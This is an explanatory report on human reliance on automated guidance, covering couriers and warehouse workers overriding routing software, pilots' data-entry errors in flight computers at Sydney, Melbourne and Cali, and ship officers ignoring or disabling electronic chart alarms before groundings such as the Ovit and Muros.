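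A much larger trial included the unaided group that this one lacked, and it showed the role of experience more clearly. INFORMS's *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with nearly 6,000 shoppers who collect groceries for customers of the delivery company Instacart. Shoppers who received AI guidance on finding products worked 3.29% faster than those without it and had a 3.83% lower refund rate. Less experienced shoppers relied on the guidance more but did not consistently do better. Experienced shoppers were better at combining it with their own judgement, especially on complex trips. However, finding products in a shop is a much simpler problem than allocating a fleet, and one of the study's authors works for Instacart's parent company.

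### How often workers override the software

Professional drivers often depart from computed routes. In a 2018 project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Li and Phillips compared the planned and actual order of stops on 55,525 delivery routes run by a soft-drink company. Crews changed the order on 75% of the routes (80% in the United States and 46% in Mexico).

The rates in warehouses are much lower. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers at the Chinese company Alibaba departed from the software's instructions for 5.8% of packages. Leroy (2025), in *Understanding variations in the order picking process*, found that workers collecting goods from the shelves at another warehouse changed the prescribed order in almost 5% of their tours. Software probably has more complete information about a warehouse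 than about a city. The figures also count different things, since a delivery route counts as changed even if only one stop is swapped.

Sun and colleagues distinguished two reasons for overriding an instruction. In an information deviation, the worker has a better solution based on information the software lacks. In a complexity deviation, the worker is unable or unwilling to carry out the instruction exactly. Only information deviations are likely to improve the plan. A complexity deviation is under-reliance if the instruction was right and the worker could have followed it.

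### Overrides that cost time

Always driving to the nearest remaining stop is easier than following a complicated route, but it can make the whole trip longer. Suppose a courier has three deliveries on one street, at 1 km east, 1.5 km west and 4 km east of the starting point. Under this rule, the courier drives 1 km east, 2.5 km back to the western stop and 5.5 km to the last one, a total of 9 km. Starting with the western stop and then driving east takes 7 km.

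In *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025) analysed 54,390 routes of 3 to 19 stops by couriers in Shanghai for the logistics company Cainiao. They predicted travel times from past deliveries and computed the fastest order of stops. The couriers' next stop matched the computed one 47% of the time. They matched 65% of the time when two packages remained, but less than 30% of the time when there were 14 or more. Couriers favoured nearby stops, and distance influenced them more than travel time did.

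The median route was predicted to take 54% longer than the computed one, and only 6.2% of routes were predicted to be as fast or faster. Couriers who had worked for more than 11 days had almost the same median as newer ones but a lower average (83% longer, against 125%), so the newer couriers' higher average came mainly from a minority of very slow routes.

The researchers computed the best routes themselves and did not know what guidance the couriers had seen, so these figures do not measure disobedience. They probably also overstate the time lost. A search for the lowest predicted time tends to select routes whose times the model underestimates, and even on the routes the couriers drove, actual times were typically about 50% longer than predicted. The calculation also left out promised delivery times and whether customers would be in.

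Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul tested whether couriers were avoiding traffic that the model had missed. If they were, the routes that the model rated slowest should have gone better than predicted, but the researchers found no such relationship. This is evidence against couriers having better information about traffic, but it is not conclusive because nobody drove the computed routes on the same days to compare times.

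Li and Phillips, who did have the company's planned routes, found a much smaller loss. Where crews had changed the order, the straight-line distance between stops rose by 2.6% on average. The increase was 1.7% in the United States and 12.1% in Mexico, where crews changed fewer routes. Li and Phillips concluded that the changes added no economic value, but extra distance alone doesn't prove that. A driver who goes slightly further to arrive when the customer is in may avoid a second trip, and Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul cite an estimate that 10–15% of packages need another delivery attempt.

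### Overrides that use what the driver knows

Drivers may know that a street fills with parents' cars when school starts, or that an office accepts parcels only at certain hours. The clearest case of a useful override comes from the older planning system at the American delivery company UPS. According to *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017), engineers arranged the streets of each area into a standard route used for two years or more. Following this route exactly would sometimes have been a mistake, because it did not account for delivery deadlines or for which streets had packages that day, so UPS taught drivers to adjust it.

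UPS later introduced ORION, which computes a new route for each driver from that day's packages and deadlines, so it has much of the information that drivers used to add themselves. According to Dataversity, Chuck Holland of UPS said that some drivers still beat the algorithm, and that the company encourages them to do what they believe is right when it falls short. Holland gave no figure for how often drivers who override ORION are right.

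Amazon's drivers frequently depart from their computed routes (Cook, Held and Helsgaun, 2021, *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*), and the company has tried to learn from these changes. In a research competition, it asked teams to predict the order in which drivers had made their deliveries, and scored the entries on 3,072 routes that the teams had not seen. The hope was to produce efficient routes that drivers would be happy to follow. A program trained this way could learn drivers' useful local knowledge, but also their habit of going to the nearest stop.

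Packers at Alibaba sometimes moved an order into a larger box than the software had chosen. Sun and colleagues built a program that predicted which packages this would happen to and adjusted the instructions in advance. In a randomised trial, the program cut the rate of switching to larger boxes from 29.5% to 23.8% among the packages it targeted, and reduced their average packing time by 4.5%. The packers had been right to reject some of the original instructions, at least in the sense that a plan designed around their behaviour worked better.

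Simpler routes can also give workers less reason to depart from them. Leroy, Caris and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical analysis of factors contributing to deviations from routing guidelines*, examined about 2.4 million warehouse picks and linked departures from the prescribed route to workload, congestion and aisle layout. De Lombaert, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *When practice catches up with planning*, then simulated warehouses where workers sometimes departed from their routes. Simple routing rules performed about as well as computing the shortest path if the warehouse arranged its goods to suit the rule.

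## Wrong positions and weights typed into flight computers

Drivers and packers who override their software are judging a finished plan, but pilots also have to supply some of the numbers a plan is based on. A flight computer turns those numbers into headings, speeds and engine settings more reliably than a person with charts and tables, but if a pilot enters a wrong number, the computer uses it in every later calculation. The official investigations of three flights show how this happens.

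### A longitude without its zero

On 10 March 2015, an AirAsia X Airbus A330 with 222 people on board was about to leave Sydney for Kuala Lumpur. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Data entry and navigational issues involving Airbus A330-343X 9M-XXM* (2016) traces the navigational problems that followed to one digit missed during data entry.

The aircraft navigated partly by inertial reference units, which sense every acceleration and turn and add them up to track its position. They need a known starting point, so the crew had to confirm the aircraft's position before the flight. The captain copied the position, a string of 16 characters, from a sign at the gate. He should have entered the longitude, 151°09.8′ east, as 15109.8, but he left out the zero. The entry became 01519.8, or 15°19.8′ east, a position near Cape Town, about 11,000 km away.

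The position error then caused a heading error, even though the computer's calculation was correct. The inertial units find directions relative to true north, while pilots steer by magnetic north, and the angle between the two depends on where the aircraft is. That angle was 12.56° east at Sydney and 23.57° west at the position off South Africa. The computer applied the South African correction, which shifted the main heading displays by about 36°. During the take-off run, they read 193° on a runway with a heading of 155°.

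The departure route required a right turn onto a heading of about 170°. With the displays showing 193°, the autopilot turned left to reach 170°. This put the aircraft on an actual heading of 132°, across the departure path of the parallel runway. An air traffic controller noticed the turn and held another aircraft that was lined up to take off from that runway.

The crew had received several warnings. The computer probably displayed a prompt to realign the units after the captain entered the position, but it looked much like the routine prompt to align them, and he believed some A330s required this step twice. The first officer later saw something flash up on the captain's display, too briefly to read, and did not mention it. Both pilots heard a chime around engine start and two more before they entered the runway. They recalled no message explaining the chimes, so they carried on. Just after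 the nose rose, an automatic voice called "terrain, terrain". The captain could see that nothing was in the way and told the first officer to continue.

The pilots also had several chances to find the error before take-off.

| Check | Why it probably failed |
|---|---|
| First officer reviews the captain's entries | He did this before every flight and rarely found an error |
| Compare the route's length and fuel with the paper flight plan | The computer measured the route from the runway, so the totals matched |
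| Confirm that the computer is using GPS | The computer had not yet rejected the GPS position |
| Compare the inertial units' positions with the flight computer's | They all depended on the same wrong starting point |
| Compare the main headings with the standby compass | The pilots said "check" without reading out the figures, and had not set both map displays to show a heading |
| Look for the aircraft and the airport on the map display | The captain's display was in a mode that showed the route but not the aircraft |

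Only some of these checks could have worked. The standby compass was independent because it responds directly to the Earth's magnetic field, and its heading differed from the main displays by nearly 40°. The GPS receivers were also independent, and their position was correct, but the design did not let them override the inertial units. The computer discarded the GPS position because it differed grossly from the inertial one. The computer would also normally have reset the aircraft's position to the start of the runway when the pilots applied take-off power, but the correction was too large to make in time. The reset might have corrected a smaller typing error without anyone noticing.

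In the air, the first officer tried to reset the navigation system and switched off two of the three inertial units, which disabled the autopilot and removed most of the information from the captain's main display. The crew wanted to return to Sydney but could now land only by sight, and the cloud there had come down to 1,700 feet. Controllers gave them headings all the way to Melbourne, about 720 km away, while the captain flew by hand. He abandoned the first approach because the aircraft was too high and too fast, and landed safely on the second, nearly two hours after take-off.

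Automatic navigation prevents the errors crews make when plotting a position by hand, such as measuring an angle wrongly on one leg of a journey. But a crew plotting a departure on a chart of Sydney could not have placed the aircraft near Cape Town, which would have been off the chart, whereas the computer accepted any longitude in the world. Airbus recommended starting from the airport's stored coordinates and adjusting them with up and down keys, which made such a large error unlikely, but the captain typed in the whole position.

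### A take-off weight 100 tonnes too low

On the night of 20 March 2009, the first officer of Emirates flight 407 entered the wrong weight into a laptop used to calculate the take-off settings. The Airbus A340 was preparing to leave Melbourne for Dubai with 275 people on board. ATSB's *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011) reports that the flight computer showed the aircraft's weight as 361.9 tonnes. The first officer meant to add a tonne for last-minute changes and enter 362.9, but typed 262.9, most likely by hitting the 2 key instead of the 3 beside it.

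A heavier aircraft needs more lift to take off, and the lift from a wing grows with the square of its speed. An aircraft that is 38% heavier therefore needs to fly about 17% faster if its wings are set the same way. It also needs more thrust to reach that speed before the runway ends. Airlines often take off at less than full power to reduce engine wear. On an Airbus, the pilots set the reduced power by entering an assumed air temperature higher than the real one. The higher the temperature they enter, the less thrust the engines produce.

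The investigators entered both weights into one of the laptops from the flight.

| Laptop result | 262.9 tonnes | 362.9 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Decision speed, after which the crew should not abandon take-off | 143 knots | 149 knots |
| Rotation speed, at which the pilot raises the nose | 145 knots | 161 knots |
| Minimum safe climbing speed if an engine fails | 154 knots | 173 knots |
| Assumed temperature | 74°C | 43°C |
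| Flap setting | 1+F | 3 |
| "Green dot" speed, the most efficient with flaps and wheels up | 225 knots | 265 knots |

The green dot speeds follow the square-root rule almost exactly, because they depend only on weight and altitude. The take-off speeds differ by less because the laptop also chose a different flap setting. Every result in the left-hand column was right for an aircraft of 262.9 tonnes.

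The aircraft accelerated too slowly, and the crew's target speeds were too low. With the correct settings, it should have reached its rotation speed of 161 knots after 2,065 metres. Instead, it took almost 2,500 metres of the runway's roughly 3,500 metres to reach 145 knots. When the first officer raised the nose, the wings could not lift the aircraft, and the tail hit the runway. The captain selected full thrust, and the aircraft left the ground beyond the end of the runway, striking a light and several antennas. The crew dumped fuel over the sea and landed back at Melbourne about an hour later. Nobody was hurt, but the underside of the rear fuselage had worn through in places.

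### Five checks that missed the wrong weight

Emirates' procedures included five checks that could have caught the wrong weight.

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Captain checks the entries on the laptop | He started, but was probably distracted |
| Pilots compare the laptop's weight with the flight computer's aloud | They left this out while the first officer was talking to air traffic control |
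| Both pilots silently compare the flight computer's weight with the one on the flight plan | If they did it, neither noticed the difference |
| First officer reads both weights aloud | He read 361.9 correctly, then read 262.9 as "326.9" and corrected himself to "362.9" |
| Pilots compare the green dot speeds from the laptop and the flight computer | The captain accepted 265 knots, although the laptop had given 225 |

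At the fourth check, the first officer thought he had miscopied the laptop's result, so he changed the 2 on the flight plan to a 3. That removed the evidence of the error without changing the speeds or the thrust. At the fifth check, the two speeds should have been within 2 knots of each other. The captain had read out 225 about a minute earlier, but he hesitated and then said "yes" to 265. The ATSB suggested he was looking for a difference in the last digit, which was 5 in both numbers.

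The pilots also compared the take-off speeds in the flight computer with those on the flight plan. They matched because both had come from the laptop. Such a check can find a copying error but not a mistake in the original calculation.

The wrong results did not look strange. Over the previous two months, the four pilots on board had flown three types of Airbus at take-off weights from about 150 to 370 tonnes, and all four had seen similar settings on an A340 of this type. The operating pilots told investigators that the figures had become "just numbers". The first officer did think the assumed temperature looked high and meant to check it, but other tasks distracted him. The crew had enough time, because the aircraft left the gate seven minutes early.

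The laptop had replaced paper charts and tables, which required more steps and so gave pilots more chances to make a mistake. Pilots still did the typing and copying, but the laptop did the calculations without showing the intermediate figures. Both operating pilots said they felt "out of the loop" when using it, much as Bainbridge had expected of people who supervise automatic equipment. Pilots using paper tables could also start from the wrong weight, but they saw the intermediate figures and had more chances to notice a mistake.

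### One letter for two beacons

The crew of American Airlines flight 965 entered a label that referred to different places on their charts and in the flight computer. The Boeing 757 was descending towards Cali, Colombia, on the night of 20 December 1995. The airport lies in a long, narrow valley between mountains up to 14,000 feet high, and its controllers had no radar. The *Cali Accident Report* (1996), by Colombia's aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, reconstructs the flight from its recorders and the flight computer's memory.

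The crew had loaded a route that passed the airport and turned back to land from the south, according to FAA's *Boeing 757-223*. The controller then offered a straight-in landing from the north. The captain accepted, which left the crew less distance to descend and a new approach to prepare. He asked to fly directly to Rozo, a radio beacon just north of the airport. The approach charts labelled Rozo "R", but in the computer R meant Romeo, a beacon about 150 nautical miles (280 km) away, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 757-223 N651AA, Wednesday 20 December 1995*.

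The Colombian government had given the letter R to both the Rozo beacon and the Romeo beacon in Bogotá. Jeppesen, which supplied the navigation data, could not give two beacons in the same country the same identifier. It entered the beacons for larger airports first, so Romeo received the R. When it entered Rozo, the database rejected the duplicate. The industry's naming rules called for the beacon's full name instead, so pilots could find Rozo only by typing all four letters.

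A pilot who typed R saw a list of beacons with their coordinates, starting with the one nearest the aircraft. This order is normally sensible because a crew about to land usually wants a nearby beacon. Romeo came first only because Rozo was not on the list.

The crew selected R without verifying that it was the beacon they wanted. They could have compared its coordinates with the chart, since the two beacons were more than two degrees of longitude apart, or checked the map display, which was quicker. In simulator tests, entering R produced a dashed line that ran off the map to the east-northeast, while the airport lay to the south. When the tester confirmed the entry, the line became solid and the simulated aircraft turned to follow it.

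The real aircraft flew east for about a minute, out of the valley. The crew then turned right, still descending and unsure of their position. The captain had trouble selecting Tulua, an earlier waypoint on the approach. According to the University of Bielefeld's account of the computer's memory, the crew entered Tulua after R, when Tulua was already behind them. The ground-proximity warning sounded less than 20 seconds after the captain suggested going direct to Rozo again. The pilots applied full power and raised the nose, but the speedbrakes, panels on the wings that slow the aircraft, were still extended. The aircraft hit a mountain at about 8,900 feet, killing 159 of the 163 people on board.

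The aircraft was flying southwest, back towards the valley rather than towards Romeo, when it hit the mountain, so the wrong beacon was only part of the cause. The crew might have survived the mistake if they had stopped descending while they worked out where they were.

The computer spared pilots the work of plotting a course to a beacon and measuring its direction. But plotting a course also showed them where the beacon was, because they had to find it on the chart first. With the computer, the crew could set a course for a beacon knowing only its label.

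### How common such errors are

The ATSB cites experimental estimates that people make errors about 3% of the time when entering a seven-digit number on a telephone keypad, and about 1% of the time in a routine task that requires care. Few such errors affect a flight. Between January 2010 and the investigation's report in 2016, Airbus received reports of 13 flights, about two a year, on which a typing error during the position set-up caused trouble. All 13 crews turned back or landed at a nearby airport.

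As an invented example, if 500 aircraft each made two flights a day and crews mistyped the position on 1% of flights, they would make 3,650 errors a year. With two reported events a year, roughly one error in 1,800 would have led to a report. The true share could be quite different, because many crews may not have typed the position in full and some errors probably went unreported. Still, pilots must be correcting most of these errors, or the errors must be too small to matter.

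The ATSB found at least one serious event involving take-off calculations a year worldwide in the two decades to 2009. The worst was the crash of a Boeing 747 freighter at Halifax, Canada, in 2004, which killed all seven crew members. These counts are minimums because the researchers included only reported or investigated events. They also do not show whether computers made such errors more or less common, which would require comparable figures from when crews used paper charts.

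The ATSB investigated a later data-entry error, on an Indonesia AirAsia A320 at Perth in November 2017, and made such errors one of its safety priorities. The airline added late changes of departure runway to its training.

### Defences against a wrong entry

A simple limit on acceptable values would have missed all three errors, because 15° east is a valid longitude, an A340 can weigh 262.9 tonnes, and Romeo was a real beacon. Software can detect such errors only by comparing the entry with other data about the flight.

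In 2013, Airbus introduced an upgrade that takes the aircraft's starting position from GPS and rejects a different position typed by a pilot. The ATSB concluded that the upgrade would have prevented the AirAsia X error. It was optional, and about 46% of the 515 aircraft concerned had it when the investigators reported. The 13 reported events all involved aircraft without the upgrade, but this is weak evidence that it works, because the count covered only those aircraft and began three years before the upgrade was available. The upgrade does not protect against a wrong GPS position.

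In 2009, Airbus announced that it was developing a function to compare the take-off speeds a pilot enters with limits calculated from the weight in the flight computer. The function displayed a warning in a simulation using the figures from flight 407 in Melbourne, but this was a single test on an error the designers already knew about. The function also relies on the flight computer having the right weight, as it did on that flight.

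The laptop could have made a similar comparison, but it took only the total weight as input. The ATSB pointed out that if crews also entered the weight without fuel and the weight of the fuel, the laptop could check the total against their sum. On flight 407, these were 226.5 and 135.3 tonnes, and their sum of 361.8 tonnes would have exposed an error of about 99 tonnes.

As a last defence, a take-off monitor would warn the crew during the run if the aircraft was accelerating too slowly. In 2011, Airbus was studying a system that would compare the actual acceleration with a calculated one, and hoped to have it ready for the A380 in 2015 and for other models by 2020. The FAA told the investigators that it had considered such systems before and found them more problematic than relying on good airmanship.

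Such a monitor would have to compare the aircraft's actual acceleration with the acceleration it needed to take off safely, or with the acceleration assumed in the laptop's calculation. The engines on flight 407 worked normally and produced the thrust the crew had set, so a monitor that calculated what a 361.9-tonne aircraft should achieve with that thrust would have found nothing wrong.

Emirates also changed its procedures so that two pilots calculate the take-off settings separately, each on their own laptop. If each mistypes the weight on one flight in 100, and their errors are unrelated, both will do so on about one flight in 10,000. Even then, their results would agree only if they made the same mistake. This estimate does not hold if both copy a wrong weight from the same document.

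Flight 407 nearly had such a check. One of the two relief pilots, a captain, usually reviewed the first officer's calculation or repeated it on the second laptop. That night the first officer was using one laptop, and people in the cockpit blocked the way to the other. After the accident, the crew calculated the settings for their landing three times, using both a laptop and the printed handbook.

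## Planning a ship's route on electronic charts

Software can catch a planning mistake only if it has something to compare the plan with. The electronic chart system on a ship's bridge has the chart, so it can warn an officer who draws a route across a sandbank. Ships have still run aground on such routes because nobody read or understood the warning.

An electronic chart display and information system (ECDIS) continuously plots the ship's position on a digital chart, normally using GPS. International rules made ECDIS compulsory in stages between 2012 and 2018 for most large ships on international voyages, and some of these ships no longer carry paper charts.

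### How the system checks a route

To plan a voyage, an officer places waypoints by clicking on the chart or typing coordinates, and the ECDIS joins them with lines. The officer also enters safety settings, which depend on the ship's draught (how deep its hull sits in the water) and how much room it needs on either side.

| Setting | What it does |
|---|---|
| Safety contour | Divides the chart into "safe" and "unsafe" water along one of its depth lines |
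| Safety depth | Shows any individual depth below this value in bold |
| Cross-track distance | Sets how far the ship may stray from the line, and so the width of the corridor that the system checks |

The route check searches the corridor for shallow water, rocks, wrecks and other charted dangers, and lists what it finds. It uses the most detailed charts loaded, whatever the screen is showing, so it can find a rock that disappears from the screen when the officer zooms out. But it does not cover anything outside the corridor, so if the cross-track distance is 0.1 nautical miles (185 metres), it will not list a rock 250 metres from the line.

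During the voyage, the ECDIS also looks ahead of the ship and should sound an alarm before it crosses the safety contour.

### Why safe water raises alerts

Suppose a ship draws 8 metres and its officers want 3 metres of water under the keel, so they set a safety contour of 11 metres. The chart has depth lines only at 10 and 20 metres, so the system uses the next deeper line, at 20 metres.

| Charted depth | Deep enough for this ship? | How the system treats it |
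|---|---|---|
| Less than 11 m | No | Unsafe |
| 11 to 20 m | Yes | Unsafe |
| More than 20 m | Yes | Safe |

A route along a channel 14 metres deep now triggers the same contour alert as a route over a bank 6 metres deep. To tell them apart, the officer has to look at the individual depths on the chart.

If a route crosses the 20-metre line 40 times and only two of the crossings lead over water that is too shallow, 38 of the 40 alerts are harmless. An officer who examines the first 20 has about a one-in-four chance of finding no danger, assuming the two real dangers are equally likely to be anywhere on the list. The officer might then naturally expect the rest to be harmless too.

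The officer could set the contour to 10 metres, which would move the boundary from the 20-metre line to the 10-metre line and get rid of many alerts. However, the display would then show water between 10 and 11 metres deep as safe. This would be reasonable if the tide added at least a metre to the charted depths throughout the passage, but someone would have to remember to move the boundary back.

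### The tanker Ovit in the Dover Strait

In the early hours of 18 September 2013, the tanker Ovit was carrying vegetable oil from Rotterdam to Brindisi when it ran aground on the Varne Bank, a shoal marked by lit buoys. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) examined the ship's electronic chart system (ECDIS) and found that the planned route went straight over the bank. MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Ovit* (2014) describes how the crew came to follow that route.

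The third officer had drawn the route three days earlier, while the ship was at anchor off Rotterdam. He was on his first contract as an officer. The master gave him the job because the second officer, who was the ship's navigator, expected to leave soon and the third officer was likely to replace him. The second officer did not supervise the work, and the master did not check it. The master was not confident with the ECDIS. On the training course, he had been embarrassed to ask questions in front of junior officers.

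The third officer checked his own route by zooming in on each leg and looking for dangers. He then ticked "no" on a checklist that asked whether there were any routing hazards. MAIB thought a careful look would have revealed the bank.

The ECDIS had a page for checking the route automatically. When the investigators opened this page, they saw a long list of possible hazards, including the risk of grounding on the Varne Bank. The words "no alarms" appeared lower on the page and referred to the data coming into the system. The investigators showed the page to the ship's officers, who took these words to mean that the route had no hazards. If the third officer had used the page, it might have reassured him too.

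The Ovit drew 7.9 metres, almost the same as the ship in the example. Its company's formula added a metre for squat, the extra depth to which a moving ship sinks in shallow water, and multiplied the result by 1.5, giving 13.35 metres. With that setting, the ECDIS would have used the 20-metre contour. The officers had left the setting at the manufacturer's default of 30 metres, so the ship often crossed the contour without being in danger.

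They had also set the cross-track distance to zero, so the system recorded many warnings that the ship was off its route. These warnings were useless, and in any case the ship needed to be off this route.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 02:30 | The chief officer takes over the watch without checking the route ahead |
| 02:51 | The ship crosses the 30-metre contour without harm |
| About 04:09 | The lights of the buoys on either side of the bank come within sight |
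| 04:11 | An alarm sounds at Dover Coastguard, and a trainee busy with another ship cancels it |
| 04:17 | The ship crosses the 30-metre contour again |
| 04:27 | The ship passes over a charted depth of 13 metres |
| 04:34 | The ship runs aground |
| 04:37 | An engineering alarm sounds, and the chief officer suspects a mechanical fault |
| 04:53 | The chief officer zooms in on the chart and realises that the ship is aground |

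A grounding alert appeared on the ECDIS screen, but the system made no sound because its software was not set up to send a signal to the speaker. Either the installers had missed this setting or someone had changed it later, and the officers had put up with the silent alarm for a considerable time. The officers had also set the system never to highlight dangers ahead, which almost certainly disabled the safety-contour alarm.

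The chief officer was using the ECDIS only to check whether the ship was close to its planned line, which it was. The display showed a general planning chart at a scale of 1:350,000, although the system held one at 1:45,000. Vertical bars across the screen indicated that detail might be missing, but he did not realise what they meant. The lookout saw flashing lights ahead and did not report them.

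This was over-reliance, since a better chart, the buoys and the route check could all have exposed the error. A lack of training does not fully explain it, because all the deck officers had taken a general ECDIS course and another on this particular model. Ten days before the grounding, an industry inspector had reported that the ship's passage plan was well prepared. The inspector was judging an earlier plan, from when the second officer was still doing the navigator's work, but also missed the broken alarm.

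The tanker floated off on the rising tide after just under three hours, with only superficial damage.

### A hazard list too long to read

Three years later, an officer on the cargo ship Muros saw the list of hazards and closed it. MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Muros* (2017) explains why this seemed reasonable to her.

The ship was sailing down the east coast of England from Teesport to Rochefort in France. Just before midnight on 2 December 2016, the master asked the second officer to change the route as she took over the watch. She dragged several waypoints to the west and looked over the new line on a zoomed-out chart. It seemed to pass close to a shoal called Cross Sand, so she zoomed in there and found it was more than a mile clear. Further north, the line seemed to pass about as close to Haisborough Sand. She assumed the gap was similar and did not zoom in,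 but the line crossed the sand.

When she saved the route, the ECDIS automatically checked it and displayed many possible hazards. The check covered the whole voyage from berth to berth, and she assumed that most of the hazards were in the harbour approaches. She closed the window and started following the new route, which the master had not seen. Less than three hours later, the ship ran aground and stayed there for six days.

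A contributor to gCaptain's forum for mariners said the route had more than 3,000 warnings. At ten seconds each, reading them would have taken over eight hours, twice the length of the officer's watch. She had changed only part of the route, so a list covering just those legs would have been much shorter.

The alarms were again disabled, which removed the last warning. MAIB thought the officer might also have fallen asleep from time to time, when an alarm would have been most useful.

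The accident closely resembled one in 2008, when the chief officer of the CFL Performer changed the ship's route on an ECDIS, the master did not check the change, and the ship ran aground on the same sandbank. MAIB found that none of the CFL Performer's officers had been trained to use the system. The officers of the Muros had been trained on the model their ship carried, so training was not enough to prevent the mistake.

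### How officers use the systems on ordinary voyages

Accident reports describe only the ships that got into trouble. To find out whether their crews were typical, MAIB and its Danish counterpart, DMAIB, studied everyday use of ECDIS. Their *Application and usability of ECDIS safety study*, published in 2021, draws on interviews with 155 users and observations on 31 ships of various types. The researchers sailed with the ships in European waters between February and July 2018.

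The two agencies found the same habits on ordinary ships. Alarms and alerts were the most common annoyance. Some officers left the alarm limits unset, some muted the sound, and some physically disabled the sounder when the software would not let them mute it. In a joint statement in DMAIB's *Application and usability of ECDIS*, the heads of the agencies reported that most operators disabled alarms or ignored alerts.

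Some planners ignored or bypassed the automatic route check and relied on looking over the route themselves. Others tried to use it but felt they could easily miss a critical warning among many minor ones. Planners often complained that they could not make the safety contour match the water that was safe for their ship. Some did not understand the difference between the safety contour and the safety depth.

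DMAIB also cite a 2019 survey about alarms on ships' bridges. In it, 45% of respondents agreed that crews silenced alarms without investigating them because so many sounded for no apparent reason. Among third officers, the figure was 60%.

Silencing alarms can make sense in a harbour. The water is shallow everywhere, a local pilot is on board, and the whole bridge team is looking out of the windows, so constant alarms would distract them. The same settings become dangerous later, when one officer is alone on watch at night. The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Lessons learned use of ECDIS maps and route planning* warns that crews may switch alarms off in port, or change a depth setting and forget to change it back.

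The study was mainly qualitative, so "most operators" is the investigators' judgement, and the interviews do not give a reliable rate for ships worldwide. The fieldwork is also more than eight years old. If these habits are as common as the investigators believe, the great majority of voyages on which crews ignore alerts must end safely. Crews usually draw a safe route in the first place or notice the danger in some other way, so ignoring alerts matters only when these other defences fail too.

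Users agreed that seeing the ship's position in real time made navigation safer and reduced their workload. They also trusted that position, and their trust was usually justified.

### The Royal Majesty's lost satellite signal

A position that is nearly always right can still cause an accident. On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. Its planned route was safe, but the ship was off that route and, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) put the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million.

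The ship had left Bermuda for Boston the day before. About 52 minutes into the voyage, the cable connection to its GPS antenna separated (NTSB 1997). The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimated the ship's position from its course and speed without accounting for wind or current. The autopilot's designers had not programmed it to detect the change, so it kept steering by the estimated positions as though they came from satellites.

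The wind and waves pushed the ship 17 miles off course to the west-southwest over about 34 hours. This average drift of half a mile an hour was too slow for anyone on the bridge to feel.

The display still looked normal, showing a latitude and longitude that changed as the ship moved, with a small "DR" for dead reckoning. According to BoatTest's *The Plight of M/V Royal Majesty*, an alarm had sounded briefly when the signal was lost, but nobody noticed it while the ship was leaving harbour. The officers then made an error of omission because the equipment did not alert them again.

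Comparing the displayed position with the planned route could not reveal the error, because the autopilot was steering to keep the two together. The officers needed to check the position against an independent source of data. The ship had a Loran-C receiver, which worked out its position from radio transmitters on land, but they did not use it to establish where they were until after the grounding.

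According to the trade magazine Professional Mariner, lookouts also reported signs of trouble, first high red lights and later "blue and white water dead ahead". The second officer acknowledged the second report but did not act on it. The master checked the chart and the programmed track and left the bridge without hearing about the red lights. After the ship hit the shoal, someone increased the radar's range, and the coast of Nantucket appeared about 10 miles to the northwest.

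A modern ECDIS warns users when it loses the satellite signal, but some crews have had their satellite positions disrupted without warning. Officers can check the position by taking bearings of landmarks and plotting them on the chart. DMAIB found that some officers considered this counterproductive, because it is fiddly to do on a screen and seldom reveals a discrepancy.

Many systems offer a quicker check: they can lay the radar image over the electronic chart, so that if the ship's position is wrong, the radar coastline doesn't match the charted one. Radar measures the distance to the coast directly and does not depend on satellites. The overlay could have exposed the Royal Majesty's error as the ship neared Nantucket, though not in the open ocean. Some inspectors do not accept this method and insist that officers plot positions by hand.

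### Whether electronic charts reduce groundings

Electronic charts should help prevent groundings. With a paper chart, an officer works out the ship's position at intervals and marks it by hand. A ship travelling at 12 knots covers three nautical miles in 15 minutes, so it can get into danger between marks. An electronic chart display and information system (ECDIS) immediately shows when the ship drifts off its route. The officer also no longer has to copy the route from one chart to another, which can introduce mistakes.

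Ships have also run onto the Varne Bank because of mistakes that have little to do with chart software. In 2006, the bulk carrier Lowlands Maine ran aground there after its crew altered course to get back to the planned track but failed to turn onto it when they reached it.

Most of the 154 seafarers surveyed in *From Paper to Digital* considered ECDIS an aid to safety, though they were also concerned about human error, poor training and inconsistent use of the safety contour. Their opinions deserve some weight because experienced officers see near misses that investigators never hear about. But users can prefer a display that misleads them, as the helicopter pilots in Friesen's experiment did.

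Accident investigations cannot settle the question either, because they record the groundings in which an ECDIS played a part but not the ones it prevented. A list of ECDIS-related groundings will also tend to grow as more ships carry the equipment, even if each ship becomes safer.

A better test would compare how often similar ships run aground with and without an ECDIS. This may be possible because the deadlines for installing one were staggered. Existing tankers, for example, had to have one by their first survey after July 2015, while many cargo ships had until 2016, 2017 or 2018. If ECDIS prevents groundings, the grounding rate should fall first among the ships that had to install it first.

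Even that comparison would be difficult. Some companies installed an ECDIS but continued to navigate mainly on paper, while others gave up paper before they had to. Groundings are also rare. If 1% of a fleet of 5,000 ships ran aground each year, and electronic charts prevented a fifth of those accidents, the annual number would fall from 50 to 40. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that large between two years. With ten years of data on each side, the fall from 500 to 400 would be fairly clear, but ships, crews and traffic would also have changed.

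It is plausible that electronic charts have made groundings rarer overall, but the surveys and investigations do not measure by how much. They give much better evidence that the route check catches fewer mistakes than it could.

### Making the warnings more useful

*Maritime safety awareness bulletin issue 14*, from Australia's maritime regulator, AMSA, advises officers to use the automatic route check with the right settings and also to look over the route at the most suitable scale. A person can miss a shoal on a zoomed-out chart, while the software finds the shoal but may bury it in a long list of warnings. Both problems affected the same officer on the Muros within a few minutes. Another officer looking over the new route at a larger scale would have had a good chance of seeing the sand.

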